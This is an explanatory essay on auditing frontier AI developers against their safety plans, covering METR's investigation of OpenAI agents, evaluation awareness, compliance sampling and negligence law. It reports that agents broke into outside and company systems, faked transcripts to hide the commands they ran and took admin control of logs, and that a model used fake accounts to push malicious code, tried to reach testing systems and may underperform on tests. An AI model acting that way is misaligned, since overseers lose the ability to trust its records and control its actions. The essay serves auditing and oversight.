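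METR also had far too much to read. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 32 working years to read at 250 words a minute. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, but found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. An auditor in this position should probably use a model from a different developer for at least part of the work, if the security rules allow it.

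Some of the records were also false. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions. Those METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. METR looked for subtler substitutions and found none, but couldn't rule them out.

### Who set the limits

OpenAI decided which dates METR would investigate, from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 onwards. That left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's fixes were adequate. An auditor checking OpenAI against its safety plan would have needed several of these answers. METR was trying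 to understand the agents' behaviour, so its report can't replace a compliance audit.

In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited the New York Times and alleged that the company had dictated the terms of the arrangement and allowed data on only a single week. This is fair as to the dates, but it leaves out the two extra visits and the broader data, which METR thought had greatly strengthened the report. No law obliged OpenAI to let METR in, so it was more open than it had to be, but it still chose which questions an outsider could answer.

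OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in METR's private report. In return, METR could publish a statement about the redactions. On the first page, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Plan auditors could copy this arrangement, because such a statement helps readers who can't see what was redacted.

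METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It acknowledged that this had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Any auditor that gets access by invitation faces the same pressure. A legal right of access reduces that pressure, but doesn't remove it if the developer can choose a different auditor the following year.

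### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Interviews are useful only if staff feel able to speak. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes the open letter in which the three denied mishandling sensitive information.

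OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't publicly specify what the researchers had shared.

Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and says he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term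 interests.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The dispute is over whether any of the people whose job was to talk to an investigator shared more than company policy allowed. The accounts overlap a little, since someone with that job can still share too much.

An auditor has reason to worry whichever account is true. The researchers wrote that communications about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. An engineer at Birch who had read the news might answer an auditor's questions as briefly as possible, even if Birch wanted full cooperation. The interview notes would then look much like notes from a company with nothing to report.

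Before the first interview, Birch could give staff clear written rules on which topics they may discuss, what they must leave out, and whom to ask if they are unsure. It could also promise not to punish anyone for answering within those rules. The rules would help the auditor and protect Birch, which could show exactly which rule someone had broken. The auditor should choose whom to interview and talk to them without a manager in the room. If staff need approval for each answer, the auditor should ask for a log of the requests and refusals.

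### When a model suspects a test

Suppose Birch gives the auditor access to everything, including the model. The auditor gives the model a chance to sabotage its developer's work, and the model behaves well. If the model detected signs of a test, that result is weaker evidence of how it would behave outside one.

Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on December 2, 2026, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

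A hypothetical calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the auditor initially thinks the model is equally likely to be well behaved or badly behaved. A well-behaved model always passes. A badly behaved one fails 90% of the time, unless it suspects a test, in which case it always passes. If the model never suspects a test, a pass raises the chance that it is well behaved from 50% to about 91%. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, a pass raises the chance only to about 51%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing.

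That is close to the worst case, because a model can suspect a test and behave exactly as it otherwise would. The effect on behaviour matters more than the suspicion, and less is known about it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), examines Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a reviewer using tools that read the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to the post, Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An auditor could ask Anthropic for this information.

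Transcripts don't always show when a model has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites UK government tests in which an earlier model, Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching transcripts for the word "test" would therefore miss most cases.

In a UK AISI security test in July, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. Better scores alone can't settle the disagreement, since either one could produce them.

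### Other evidence to rely on

Bad behaviour in a test is strong evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence. If Birch dismisses a failed test because the model "knew it wasn't real", the auditor should ask how the model could have known.

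Transcripts can show behavior that scores leave out. In work published in July, UK AISI described a model given a cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. The score alone would have shown only that the model hadn't solved the task. The institute also warned that its rates of detected cheating were lower bounds, because its monitor could miss some cases.

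Records of a model's ordinary work are often more informative than another test, since a model doing a real job has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. OpenAI already monitors training and internal use, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that the company also has auditing agents look for misbehaviour. An auditor can ask for the resulting alerts and for records of what staff did about them. But these monitors have limits, and UK AISI finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

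Logs are also more reliable if models can't alter them. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over systems that ran the message board, and OpenAI collected METR's copy of the board on July 20. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially changed the messages, but couldn't be sure. A developer can reduce this doubt by copying each log entry, as it is written, to storage that no model can reach.

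Records from outsiders are better still. Hugging Face published its own account of when it cut the agents off, which matched the transcripts from OpenAI. For Birch, such records might be a cloud provider's bills, a security firm's test report or complaints from customers.

Auditors can do much of a plan audit from ordinary records, without relying on how a model behaves in tests. They can check, for example, whether the committee met before the release and whether a departed engineer still had access to the weights.

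Birch's biology evaluation is harder to audit, because a low score lets the company release the model. A model that performed below its ability on the test would help Birch stay under its threshold, perhaps without anyone at the company knowing. The auditor could compare the score with the model's results in chemistry and general science, and ask Birch's biologists how useful they find the model in their daily work. If they rely on it for problems harder than those it failed in the test, Birch would need to explain the low score.

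## Testing compliance and writing the conclusion

Birch promises in its safety plan, "We complete a risk evaluation before every internal deployment." Early in 2029, an auditor has to report on whether Birch kept this promise throughout 2028, when it made 240 internal deployments. The auditor would also have to test compliance with other duties in section 10 of the Illinois Act, but this promise shows how the work goes from the first request to the signature.

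The auditor settles what the sentence means before asking for any files. Birch confirms in writing that an internal deployment happens whenever a new model version, or an old version with new tools, starts running for staff or automated agents. The auditor can't take the definition from the Act, because "deploy" there means only making a model available to third parties, and the Act covers internal use separately.

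Birch also signs an assertion that it complied. If it refused, PCAOB's *AT Section 601*, a 2001 standard for reporting on compliance with laws and contracts, would normally require the auditor to withdraw. Where the law requires the audit, the auditor can stay but must decline to give an opinion, unless the evidence supports a finding that the company failed to comply. The AICPA's current section, AT-C 315, also applies to nonfinancial requirements, according to O'Reilly's *AT-C 315 Compliance Attestation*. The older standard is still useful because it includes model reports that Birch's auditor could adapt.

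### Checking that the list is complete

Birch hands over a list of 238 deployments. Starting by sampling from this list would be a mistake, because the sample would miss any deployment that nobody recorded, and an unrecorded deployment may well be one that nobody evaluated. PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives a comparable example from accounting. An auditor looking for sales that a company left out of its books should start from the shipping documents, since the books contain only recorded sales.

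Birch's equivalent of a shipping document is a record that a model started running. The auditor gets the log from Birch's computing cluster, which the safety team doesn't control, and matches every entry with Birch's list by version identifier. The log shows 252 starts, but 12 were restarts after crashes, with nothing changed, which leaves 240 deployments. Two of these aren't on the list. One is a routine update to a coding assistant, which has an evaluation file that someone forgot to list. The other is a research model that a team gave to a group of automated agents one Saturday in August, and Birch has no file on it.

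The log could have gaps too. The auditor compares the machines that send entries to the log with Birch's equipment inventory and cloud bills, in case some machines run models without logging them. It also checks the days around each New Year, because a December 31 deployment recorded as January 2 would drop out of the audit. The auditor can rely on the list of 240 only after these checks.

Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires audits. If Birch had run one in 2027, it might have found that its list didn't match its log.

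### How much a sample of 59 can show

Reading an evaluation file properly takes hours, so the auditor would prefer not to read all 240. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US agency that inspects meat and poultry, gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one violation:

p = 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

Here *v* is the true share of violations and *n* is the number of items in the sample. If Birch had skipped 5% of its evaluations, a sample of 59 would include at least one skipped evaluation about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). So if all 59 files are in order, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that Birch's violation rate is below about 5%. This means that a company with a rate of 5% or more would get a clean sample less than one time in twenty, not that there is a 95% chance that Birch's rate is below 5%.

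For a 1% limit, the formula gives 299 files, which is more than Birch has. But the formula assumes a very large population. On a short list, each file the auditor reads reduces the number left unread, so an exact calculation for 240 deployments gives somewhat better results.

| Files read, all in order | Most evaluations Birch could have skipped, with 95% confidence | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
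| 59 | 10 | 4.2% |
| 151 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 228 | 0 | 0% |

To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor therefore has to read 151 files, so it may be worth reading the other 89 as well.

Official rules for other kinds of audit often fix the sample size. HUD, the US housing department, gives a minimum of 65 items for 95% confidence and a 5% limit when the population exceeds 200. A US fuel rule reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, let auditors use 29 items for any population of 66 or more, which is enough for a 10% limit. Illinois doesn't set a number. One auditor could read 29 of Birch's files and another all 240, and both could report that Birch "substantially complied". Readers therefore need to know how many files the auditor read.

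A single failure considerably raises the upper limit on the failure rate. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from an AICPA guide, puts the limit at 2.4% for a sample of 125 with no failures, 3.8% with one failure, and 5.0% with two. In a sample of 59, one failure would raise the limit from about 5% to nearly 8%. The auditor can't avoid this by replacing the failed file with another. If a file is missing, the auditor should look for other evidence of the evaluation, count the file as a failure if there is none, and ask why it is missing.

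The 5% limit comes from accounting. The PCAOB suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when an auditor wants to rely heavily on a control, such as a manager's approval of each payment. It also notes that a payment made without the required approval may still be proper. For Birch, 5% would mean 12 deployments without an evaluation, and how much that matters depends on which deployments they were.

### Reading every high-risk file

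To use invented figures, suppose that skipping the evaluation of a routine update carries a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, while skipping it for the August research model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance. Skipping that one evaluation would then be about four times as dangerous as skipping all the other 239 (0.001 against 0.000239). A low overall rate of skipped evaluations would therefore not show that the risk was low if the one skipped was for this model.

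If the auditor randomly picks 59 of 240 deployments, the chance of including any particular one is about 25%, so the sample would probably miss a given high-risk deployment. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, auditors should individually examine any items for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample, and high-risk deployments clearly meet that test.

The auditor has to decide which deployments are high-risk without using the evaluation results, because a skipped evaluation produces no results and a poor one may make a dangerous model look harmless. The auditor can use facts available at launch, such as how much computing power was used to train the model, how capable its predecessor was, what systems the new model could reach, and whether it could act without anyone's approval. Birch can comment on these criteria but shouldn't choose them.

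By these rules, 30 of the 240 deployments are high-risk. The auditor looks for all 30 files, reads those that exist, and takes a random sample of 59 from the other 210. All 59 are in order, which supports the conclusion that Birch skipped at most eight of those 210 evaluations. Among the 30 high-risk deployments, the auditor finds three problems.

### Grading the three findings

The problems are a late evaluation in March, a missing one in August and a badly run one in October. The auditor has to decide which are material, meaning serious enough to matter to readers of the report. According to the PCAOB, materiality depends on the nature of the requirement, the nature and frequency of the failures, and what the report's users need and expect, so there is no fixed percentage for deciding it.

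In March, staff started using a new model on a Monday, and the testers finished evaluating it on Wednesday. It scored far below Birch's threshold, but the delay still broke the promise to evaluate models before staff use them, because nobody knew on Monday that the score would be low. The delay probably isn't material, since it was short and the auditor found no others. Several such delays would be material, as would a single one if the model had scored above the threshold. Under the IAASB's own edition of ISAE 3000 (Revised), *Assurance Engagements Other Than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, auditors record every uncorrected misstatement that isn't clearly trivial and consider them both individually and together. The auditor should record the March delay in the same way.

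The August failure is material even though it was only one deployment in 240, or 0.4%. Birch gave a powerful model to agents with wide access to its systems without knowing what the model could do. Birch offers to evaluate a saved copy now. A low score would be reassuring about that weekend, but Birch would still have skipped the evaluation.

The auditor also asks why the model launched without an evaluation on file. The research team had used a launch tool that bypassed the release system, which normally blocks such models. The same tool had launched six other models, which had evaluations only because someone had remembered to request them. The problem could therefore easily happen again, which the auditor wouldn't have learned by counting files.

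The October case is harder. The testers evaluated the model on time but gave it only one attempt at each question and no tools, and it scored 22%. Birch's test protocol calls for ten attempts and tools. When Birch repeats the evaluation under the protocol at the auditor's request, the model scores 41%, still below the 50% threshold.

Birch breached its plan because the plan says that evaluations follow the protocol. If the plan had promised only "a risk evaluation", Birch could argue that it had done one, and the auditor might have to mention the poor methods separately. In the PCAOB's example of reporting on vague requirements, the report needn't explain the criterion if a rule requires a company to maintain $25,000 in capital, but if the rule requires "adequate capital", the report should identify how the auditor judged what was adequate. The auditor's report on Birch should likewise name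 the protocol.

The auditor decides that the October failure is material because the score nearly doubled and Birch had relied on the lower one. Another auditor could reasonably disagree, since a proper test would have led to the same decision. Seeing both scores and the threshold would help readers.

### What "substantially complied" could mean

The auditor must now use these findings to reach the conclusion that Illinois requires. The Act doesn't define "substantially complied" and no court has ruled on its meaning, so it could mean at least three things.

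It could mean that the company complied nearly all the time. Birch has three known failures in 240 deployments, so it would pass easily. But a company could lower its failure rate just by making more deployments. If Birch had split its routine updates into smaller ones and made 2,400 deployments, the same three failures would be about 0.1% of deployments instead of 1.25%.

It could also mean that the company achieved the purpose of the requirement despite some lapses, which is roughly how courts have often treated substantial performance of a contract. The purpose of Birch's promise is to find out what a model can do before using it. Birch did this for most models, but not for the August model, when it may have mattered most.

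Third, it could mean much the same as complying "in all material respects", the phrase accountants use. Birch would then need an exception for August and October. This seems the most workable reading, because auditors already know how to apply it and it accounts for how serious each failure was.

Under the Illinois General Assembly text, a developer can apparently have substantially complied despite a material deviation. The text calls for a description of whether the developer substantially complied and then, "if applicable", of material deviations.

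The Attorney General could sue Birch for a penalty over the August deployment even if the auditor found substantial compliance, because the clause that penalises breaches of a developer's own plan doesn't contain the word "substantially". The size of the penalty does depend on how severe the violation is. The PCAOB's model reports include a statement that the auditor's work isn't a legal determination, and Birch's report should have one too.

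The auditor should write down its definition of substantial compliance before testing starts and print it in the report. For example, it could define the term as compliance in all material respects, and add that using a high-risk model without an evaluation is always a material breach. Birch would then have to raise any objections before anyone knew the results.

Reporting on each duty separately would also help, and the IAASB standard allows this when a subject has several aspects. If the auditor gave a single conclusion on all of section 10, a year of paperwork filed on time could make the August failure look minor.

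### Choosing the form of the conclusion

Auditors use four forms of conclusion. The table shows when each would apply to Birch.

| Form | When the auditor uses it | What it would take at Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | There is enough evidence and no material failure | Only the late evaluation in March |
| Qualified | There is a material failure, or a gap in the evidence that could hide one, but its effects are limited | The failures in August and October |
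| Adverse | Material failures are pervasive | Research teams regularly skipped evaluations |
| Disclaimed | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and the possible effects are pervasive | Birch refused to provide the cluster log |

In a qualified conclusion, the auditor states that the company complied "except for" the problem described. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor states that it didn't comply, and in a disclaimer, the auditor gives no conclusion. The choice often depends on whether the problem is "pervasive". IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, a standard for audits of financial statements, applies that term to effects that spread beyond specific items, that could involve a substantial proportion of the statements, or, for disclosures, that are fundamental to readers' understanding.

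A qualified conclusion seems right for Birch, since 28 of the 30 high-risk deployments had no material problem and the sample of the other deployments was clean. There is a case for an adverse conclusion, based on how securities brokers are treated. Under PCAOB's *Attestation Standard No. 1*, a single instance of non-compliance at the end of the year with the net capital rule, which makes brokers hold enough liquid funds to meet their obligations, generally requires an adverse conclusion. An unevaluated research model could do more damage than a shortfall in one broker's capital. But the strict treatment of brokers comes from a specific standard, and Illinois has no equivalent.

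Gaps in the evidence can also change the conclusion. Suppose a disk failure had destroyed three of the 59 sampled files. If the raw test results survived on another system, the auditor could use those and give a clean conclusion on that part of the work. If nothing survived, the auditor would face a scope limitation, meaning it couldn't get evidence it needed. It would have to qualify the conclusion if the lost files could have shown a material failure.

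If Birch had refused to provide the cluster log, the auditor couldn't have known how many deployments were missing from the list. It would have had to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw. It couldn't have given an adverse conclusion for that reason alone, because a missing log doesn't prove that Birch skipped any evaluations. If the auditor had learned about the August deployment some other way, it would have had to describe both that failure and the missing log.

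At the end of the work, the auditor asks Birch for a letter confirming that it has disclosed every failure it knows of and made all relevant documents available. Under the PCAOB's compliance standard, an auditor cannot give a clean conclusion if the client refuses to sign, and the refusal is ordinarily enough reason to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

The Illinois Act requires the audit report to describe whether the developer substantially complied. A disclaimer reaches no conclusion, so it arguably doesn't meet this requirement, and the developer could face a penalty for not having had the required audit. That risk gives Birch a good reason to hand over the log, but also a reason to press for a qualified conclusion when the auditor has too little evidence for one.

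### What the Illinois report must contain

The Act lists seven things that the auditor's report must include.

| Required content | What Birch's report would contain |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer substantially complied | The qualified conclusion and the auditor's definition of the phrase |
| Any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations | The August and October failures, Birch's reasons for them, and advice to make the launch tool check for an evaluation |
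| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including the role and power of senior staff | How the tool bypassed the release system, and whether anyone could have stopped the launch |
| The people involved in the audit | Their names |
| Procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts | For example, a specialist's past work for Birch |
| The methodology and the nature of the information reviewed | The matching of the log, the 30 high-risk deployments, the sample of 59 and any limits on access |
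| The lead auditor's signature certifying the results | The signature |

The auditor should make clear which explanations come from Birch. If the research team says it was in a hurry, the report can give that as the team's reason without endorsing it. On internal controls, Latham & Watkins expect auditors to check whether the people responsible have enough authority and resources, and suggest that developers document how staff escalate critical safety incidents. The March delay could go in the part of the report on internal controls, since it isn't material but does show a weakness.

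The list doesn't expressly require the report to state several things that readers need: the period covered, the version of the plan, who wrote the plan, and whether anyone assessed its adequacy. The auditor can add all of these. Under the IAASB's standard, a report must identify the criteria and, if they serve a specific purpose, warn readers that the results may not suit other purposes. The report must also keep recommendations clearly separate from the conclusion, so that advice doesn't soften a bad finding.

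### What Birch may redact

Birch can redact the published report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but not to avoid embarrassment. It could probably remove the technical details of how the launch tool bypassed the release system, because an attacker might use them. It might also have good reasons to remove the name of an unreleased model or the questions in a biology test. It would struggle to justify removing the fact that it used a high-risk model without evaluating it.

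For each redaction, Birch must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The auditor can reduce arguments over redactions by putting sensitive details in an annex and keeping them out of the conclusion and the main description of each failure. Readers will then have reason to be suspicious if the published conclusion is redacted.

Birch must also publish a high-level summary of the findings, which is probably all most people will read. The Act doesn't specify who writes it. If Birch wrote "independent auditor confirms substantial compliance" and left out August, the summary might break the Act's ban on materially misleading statements about compliance with the plan. It would be better if the contract let the auditor write the summary, or at least approve it.

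### Two conclusions from the same facts

An auditor could describe Birch's year like this:

> We independently audited Birch's frontier safety programme for 2028. With limited exceptions, Birch substantially complied with its commitments to evaluate and manage catastrophic risk. Birch has an established process for testing its models before use.

Birch could defend each of these sentences, but a hospital choosing between Birch and Alder would probably take them to mean that an expert had checked Birch's models and found them reasonably safe. "Frontier safety programme" makes the subject sound much wider than one company's promises, and "limited exceptions" omits that one of them involved a powerful model and a group of automated agents.

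Another auditor with the same evidence could write:

> Birch wrote the safety plan that we used as our criteria. The plan requires a risk evaluation, following Birch's test protocol, before every internal deployment. In August 2028 Birch gave a high-risk research model to automated agents without evaluating it. In October it evaluated another high-risk model using weaker methods than its protocol requires. In our opinion, except for these two failures, Birch complied with this requirement in all material respects from January 1 to December 31, 2028. We did not assess whether following the plan would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including whether Birch's threshold for biological weapons is low enough. This report is not a legal determination.

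Birch may complain that the sentence about adequacy sounds like a criticism. The auditor can reply that Alder's report would need the same sentence, since nobody assessed Alder's plan either. A bigger problem is that readers tend to skip warnings that appear in every report. Mentioning the biological threshold may help, because the hospital then knows exactly what to ask Birch about. The auditor should also keep the warning in the same paragraph as the opinion, so that Birch can't easily quote the opinion without the warning.

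Before signing in March 2029, the auditor learns that Birch skipped another high-risk evaluation in January. This happened outside the audit period, and the auditor had no duty to look for it. But under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor should disclose a later failure it knows about if readers would otherwise be misled, so it adds a paragraph about the skipped evaluation. It then dates the report to the day it finished its work, and the lead auditor signs.

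## What an audit is worth as evidence of due care

A clean audit report may matter most after something goes wrong. Suppose a science graduate uses Birch's model to help make a biological weapon, and the attack kills or seriously injures 60 people. The victims and their families sue. Birch's lawyers will want the jury to see the auditor's opinion, and the court has to decide what the opinion proves.

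The families would most likely sue for negligence. Under American law, they would have to show that Birch owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused their injuries. California's Civil Code, which a Senate floor analysis of SB 813 summarises, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

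Birch may sincerely believe in its threshold and still be negligent. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) describe an 1837 English case about a man whose neighbours repeatedly warned him that his hay might catch fire. He believed it wouldn't, but it did, and the court held him liable for the damage to nearby buildings.

In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand put the test as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

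B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. In the earlier invented figures, Alder's extra safeguards would cost Birch $4.6 billion in delay and cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth $10 billion. Skipping them would be negligent, even though the same model passed the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks. If the safeguards cut the chance by only 0.3 points, worth $3 billion, Birch could reasonably skip them. Juries seldom get figures this neat, and judges usually just ask them what a reasonable person would have done.

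An auditor who checks compliance with the plan doesn't estimate either side of that comparison. So Birch will probably rely instead on having done what its rivals do, complied with the law on safety plans, and followed its own plan.

An audit would not help a developer much if a court applied strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts have sometimes applied it to technologies that people started using before anyone understood the risks, such as early aviation. Whether frontier AI belongs in that group is an open question.

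### Doing what rivals do

The leading case on industry custom concerns two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, which in March 1928 were each towing three coal barges up the coast from Norfolk, Virginia. They passed a safe anchorage in fair weather around midnight, ran into a gale the next day, and each lost its last barge. Radio receivers would have brought them storm warnings in time to shelter, but neither tug carried one. Their owner could point out that many other tugs didn't either.

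Hand (1932), in *The T. J. Hooper*, held the owner responsible anyway. Common practice is usually reasonable, he wrote, but a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and courts have the final say. He also noted that some tugs did have receivers, and was willing to say that their owners were right and the others too slack. The families suing Birch would rely on that passage, because Alder had decided that the extra safeguards were necessary. Birch could answer that a radio set was cheap and fairly reliable, while Alder's safeguards took six weeks.

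The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, takes the same approach in section 13. Following custom is evidence of due care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive.

Frontier developers generally test models before release and publish safety plans, so Birch can show that it followed custom by doing both. But developers may have no custom for setting thresholds, which differ so much that Birch can't say it chose the usual one. There are also only about five leading companies, so an apparent custom could be three firms copying each other.

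Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported cases on technology and found that complying with a standard is almost never conclusive, and that failing to comply rarely loses a case by itself. Their sample is fairly small, but the pattern held across industries from railroads to medical devices. They place AI in a "pre-standard" phase and expect courts to use AI standards mainly to support expert witnesses and to show which precautions were feasible. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, for example, the judge let Tesla use an engineering standard that classifies automated driving to argue that its system needed a driver's full attention, but the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

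### Complying with a statute, and breaking one

Under Section 16 of the Restatement, complying with a statute, much like complying with custom, is evidence of due care, but a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have done more. That is because legislators usually mean to set a minimum, can't foresee every situation, and may not update a law when technology changes. A jury cannot fault a company for omitting a precaution that would have been illegal, but nothing in the Illinois or California laws would have stopped Birch from adding safeguards.

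How much compliance proves about due care depends on what the statute requires. Illinois requires Birch to describe its approach to thresholds and then follow its plan, so compliance is very little evidence that the threshold was low enough.

Birch's position would be different if an official had examined and approved its safeguards. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Riegel v. Medtronic*, in which the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device preempted, or blocked, state-law claims that would have imposed different safety requirements. No official in Illinois approves safety plans, so Birch has no comparable approval to rely on.

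Breaking a statute is more serious. Under section 14, a company is negligent *per se* if it violates, without an excuse, a statute designed to prevent the kind of accident it caused and to protect people like the victim. States differ in how much weight they give the violation. California presumes negligence but lets the defendant show that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done, while Illinois courts generally treat the violation as evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

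Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, reports that many scholars consider the rules on negligence per se, regulatory compliance and preemption muddled. Statutes that require a company to follow a document it wrote itself are unlikely to make these rules clearer.

### Following or breaking one's own rules

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana. Under the store's manual, staff had to deal with spills at once and never leave them unattended. The judge told the jury that breaking these rules tended to show the level of care that Wal-Mart itself considered ordinary. The jury put Wright's losses at $600,000 but found her 30% at fault, so it awarded her $420,000.

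In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Boehm found two mistakes in the jury instruction. First, a company's rules may go beyond ordinary care or serve purposes unrelated to safety, such as keeping the shop neat. Second, the legal test is what a reasonable person would do, so Wal-Mart's own opinion of ordinary care did not matter, even if the manual recorded it. He added that a company that sincerely thinks it is being careful has no defence if it falls short of ordinary care.

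The jury could still see the manual, and Wal-Mart didn't object to that. Boehm quotes a Florida court that would admit a company's rules but expressly caution the jury that those rules aren't the legal standard. New York's highest court went further in *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), holding that breaking a rule that demands more than reasonable care can't count as evidence of negligence. Boehm thought Indiana's approach was healthy because it lets companies aim for best practice without making it a legal requirement.

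The worry behind these cases applies to safety plans too. If courts treated every internal rule as binding, a company's safest course would be to write fewer and weaker rules. At the trial, Wal-Mart's own former managers disagreed about whether the manual covered the garden area, a kind of dispute that plan auditors would recognise.

A safety plan differs from a shop manual because California and Illinois make it unlawful for a large frontier developer to break its plan. Suppose Alder releases a model without the extra safeguards its plan requires, and a graduate uses that model in the same kind of attack. The victims could argue that Alder broke a statute designed to prevent catastrophes, and so was negligent under section 14.

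Alder can answer that courts defer to a statute because the legislature has decided what care requires, but here the legislature left that decision to Alder. Treating the breach as negligence per se would let a company's own document fix its legal duty, which Boehm refused to do. Two companies could then do the same thing and owe the public different amounts of care because one had written a stricter plan. Alder's argument seems better in principle, but the victims have the plainer reading of the statutes, and no court seems to have decided the question.

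Alder might also dispute whether the attack was the kind of accident the statute addresses. If the attack had 60 victims, it would exceed the Illinois threshold of 50 for catastrophic risk, but if it had 12, Alder could argue that the legislature had something larger in mind. The section 15 excuse for confusingly presented statutory requirements would probably fail, at least if the confusing words were in Alder's own plan.

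### The same attack under two plans

In this comparison, the developers Alder and Birch have equally capable models, release them without the extra safeguards, and face the same claims after the same attack. Birch followed its lenient plan, but Alder breached its strict one.

| Evidence | Birch | Alder | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals do | Alder's published plan shows that a competitor thought the safeguards necessary | Birch's release shows that a competitor managed without them | Alder, slightly |
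| The law on safety plans | Birch complied, though the law asked little | Alder broke it, and a court might presume negligence | Birch |
| The company's own plan | Birch followed it, which proves consistency more than care | The jury will probably hear about the breach | Birch |
| Whether the danger was foreseeable | Birch's plan doesn't mention graduates, but its test logs show that the model helped them | Alder's plan describes this very danger | Birch |
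| The audit report | Clean | Lists a material failure | Birch |
| What the safeguards would have cost and prevented | The same | The same | Neither |

The last row ought to decide both cases, because it is the only one about whether leaving out the safeguards was reasonable, and the companies are equal on it. But jurors can follow "they broke their own safety rules" more easily than an expert's estimate of attack probabilities, so Birch would go to trial in a stronger position even though it behaved no better.

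If Alder had kept its promise, it would have been in the best position of all. The safeguards might have stopped the attack, and if they hadn't, Alder could have shown that it took precautions a rival skipped. A strict plan therefore helps a company that is sure it will follow the plan but is a liability for one that isn't, which gives developers one more reason to write lenient plans.

New York's rule would keep evidence of Alder's breach from the jury, but only if Alder's threshold demanded more than reasonable care. The judge would first have to decide whether it did, which is the parties' main disagreement.

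The victims would also have to prove causation. If the graduate would have succeeded even with Alder's filters in place, the missing filters didn't cause the harm. Most claims based on paperwork failures should fail for this reason. Birch breached its plan by finishing an evaluation two days late, but the score was low, and an attack months later would have happened even if the evaluation had been on time.

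### California's suit against OpenAI

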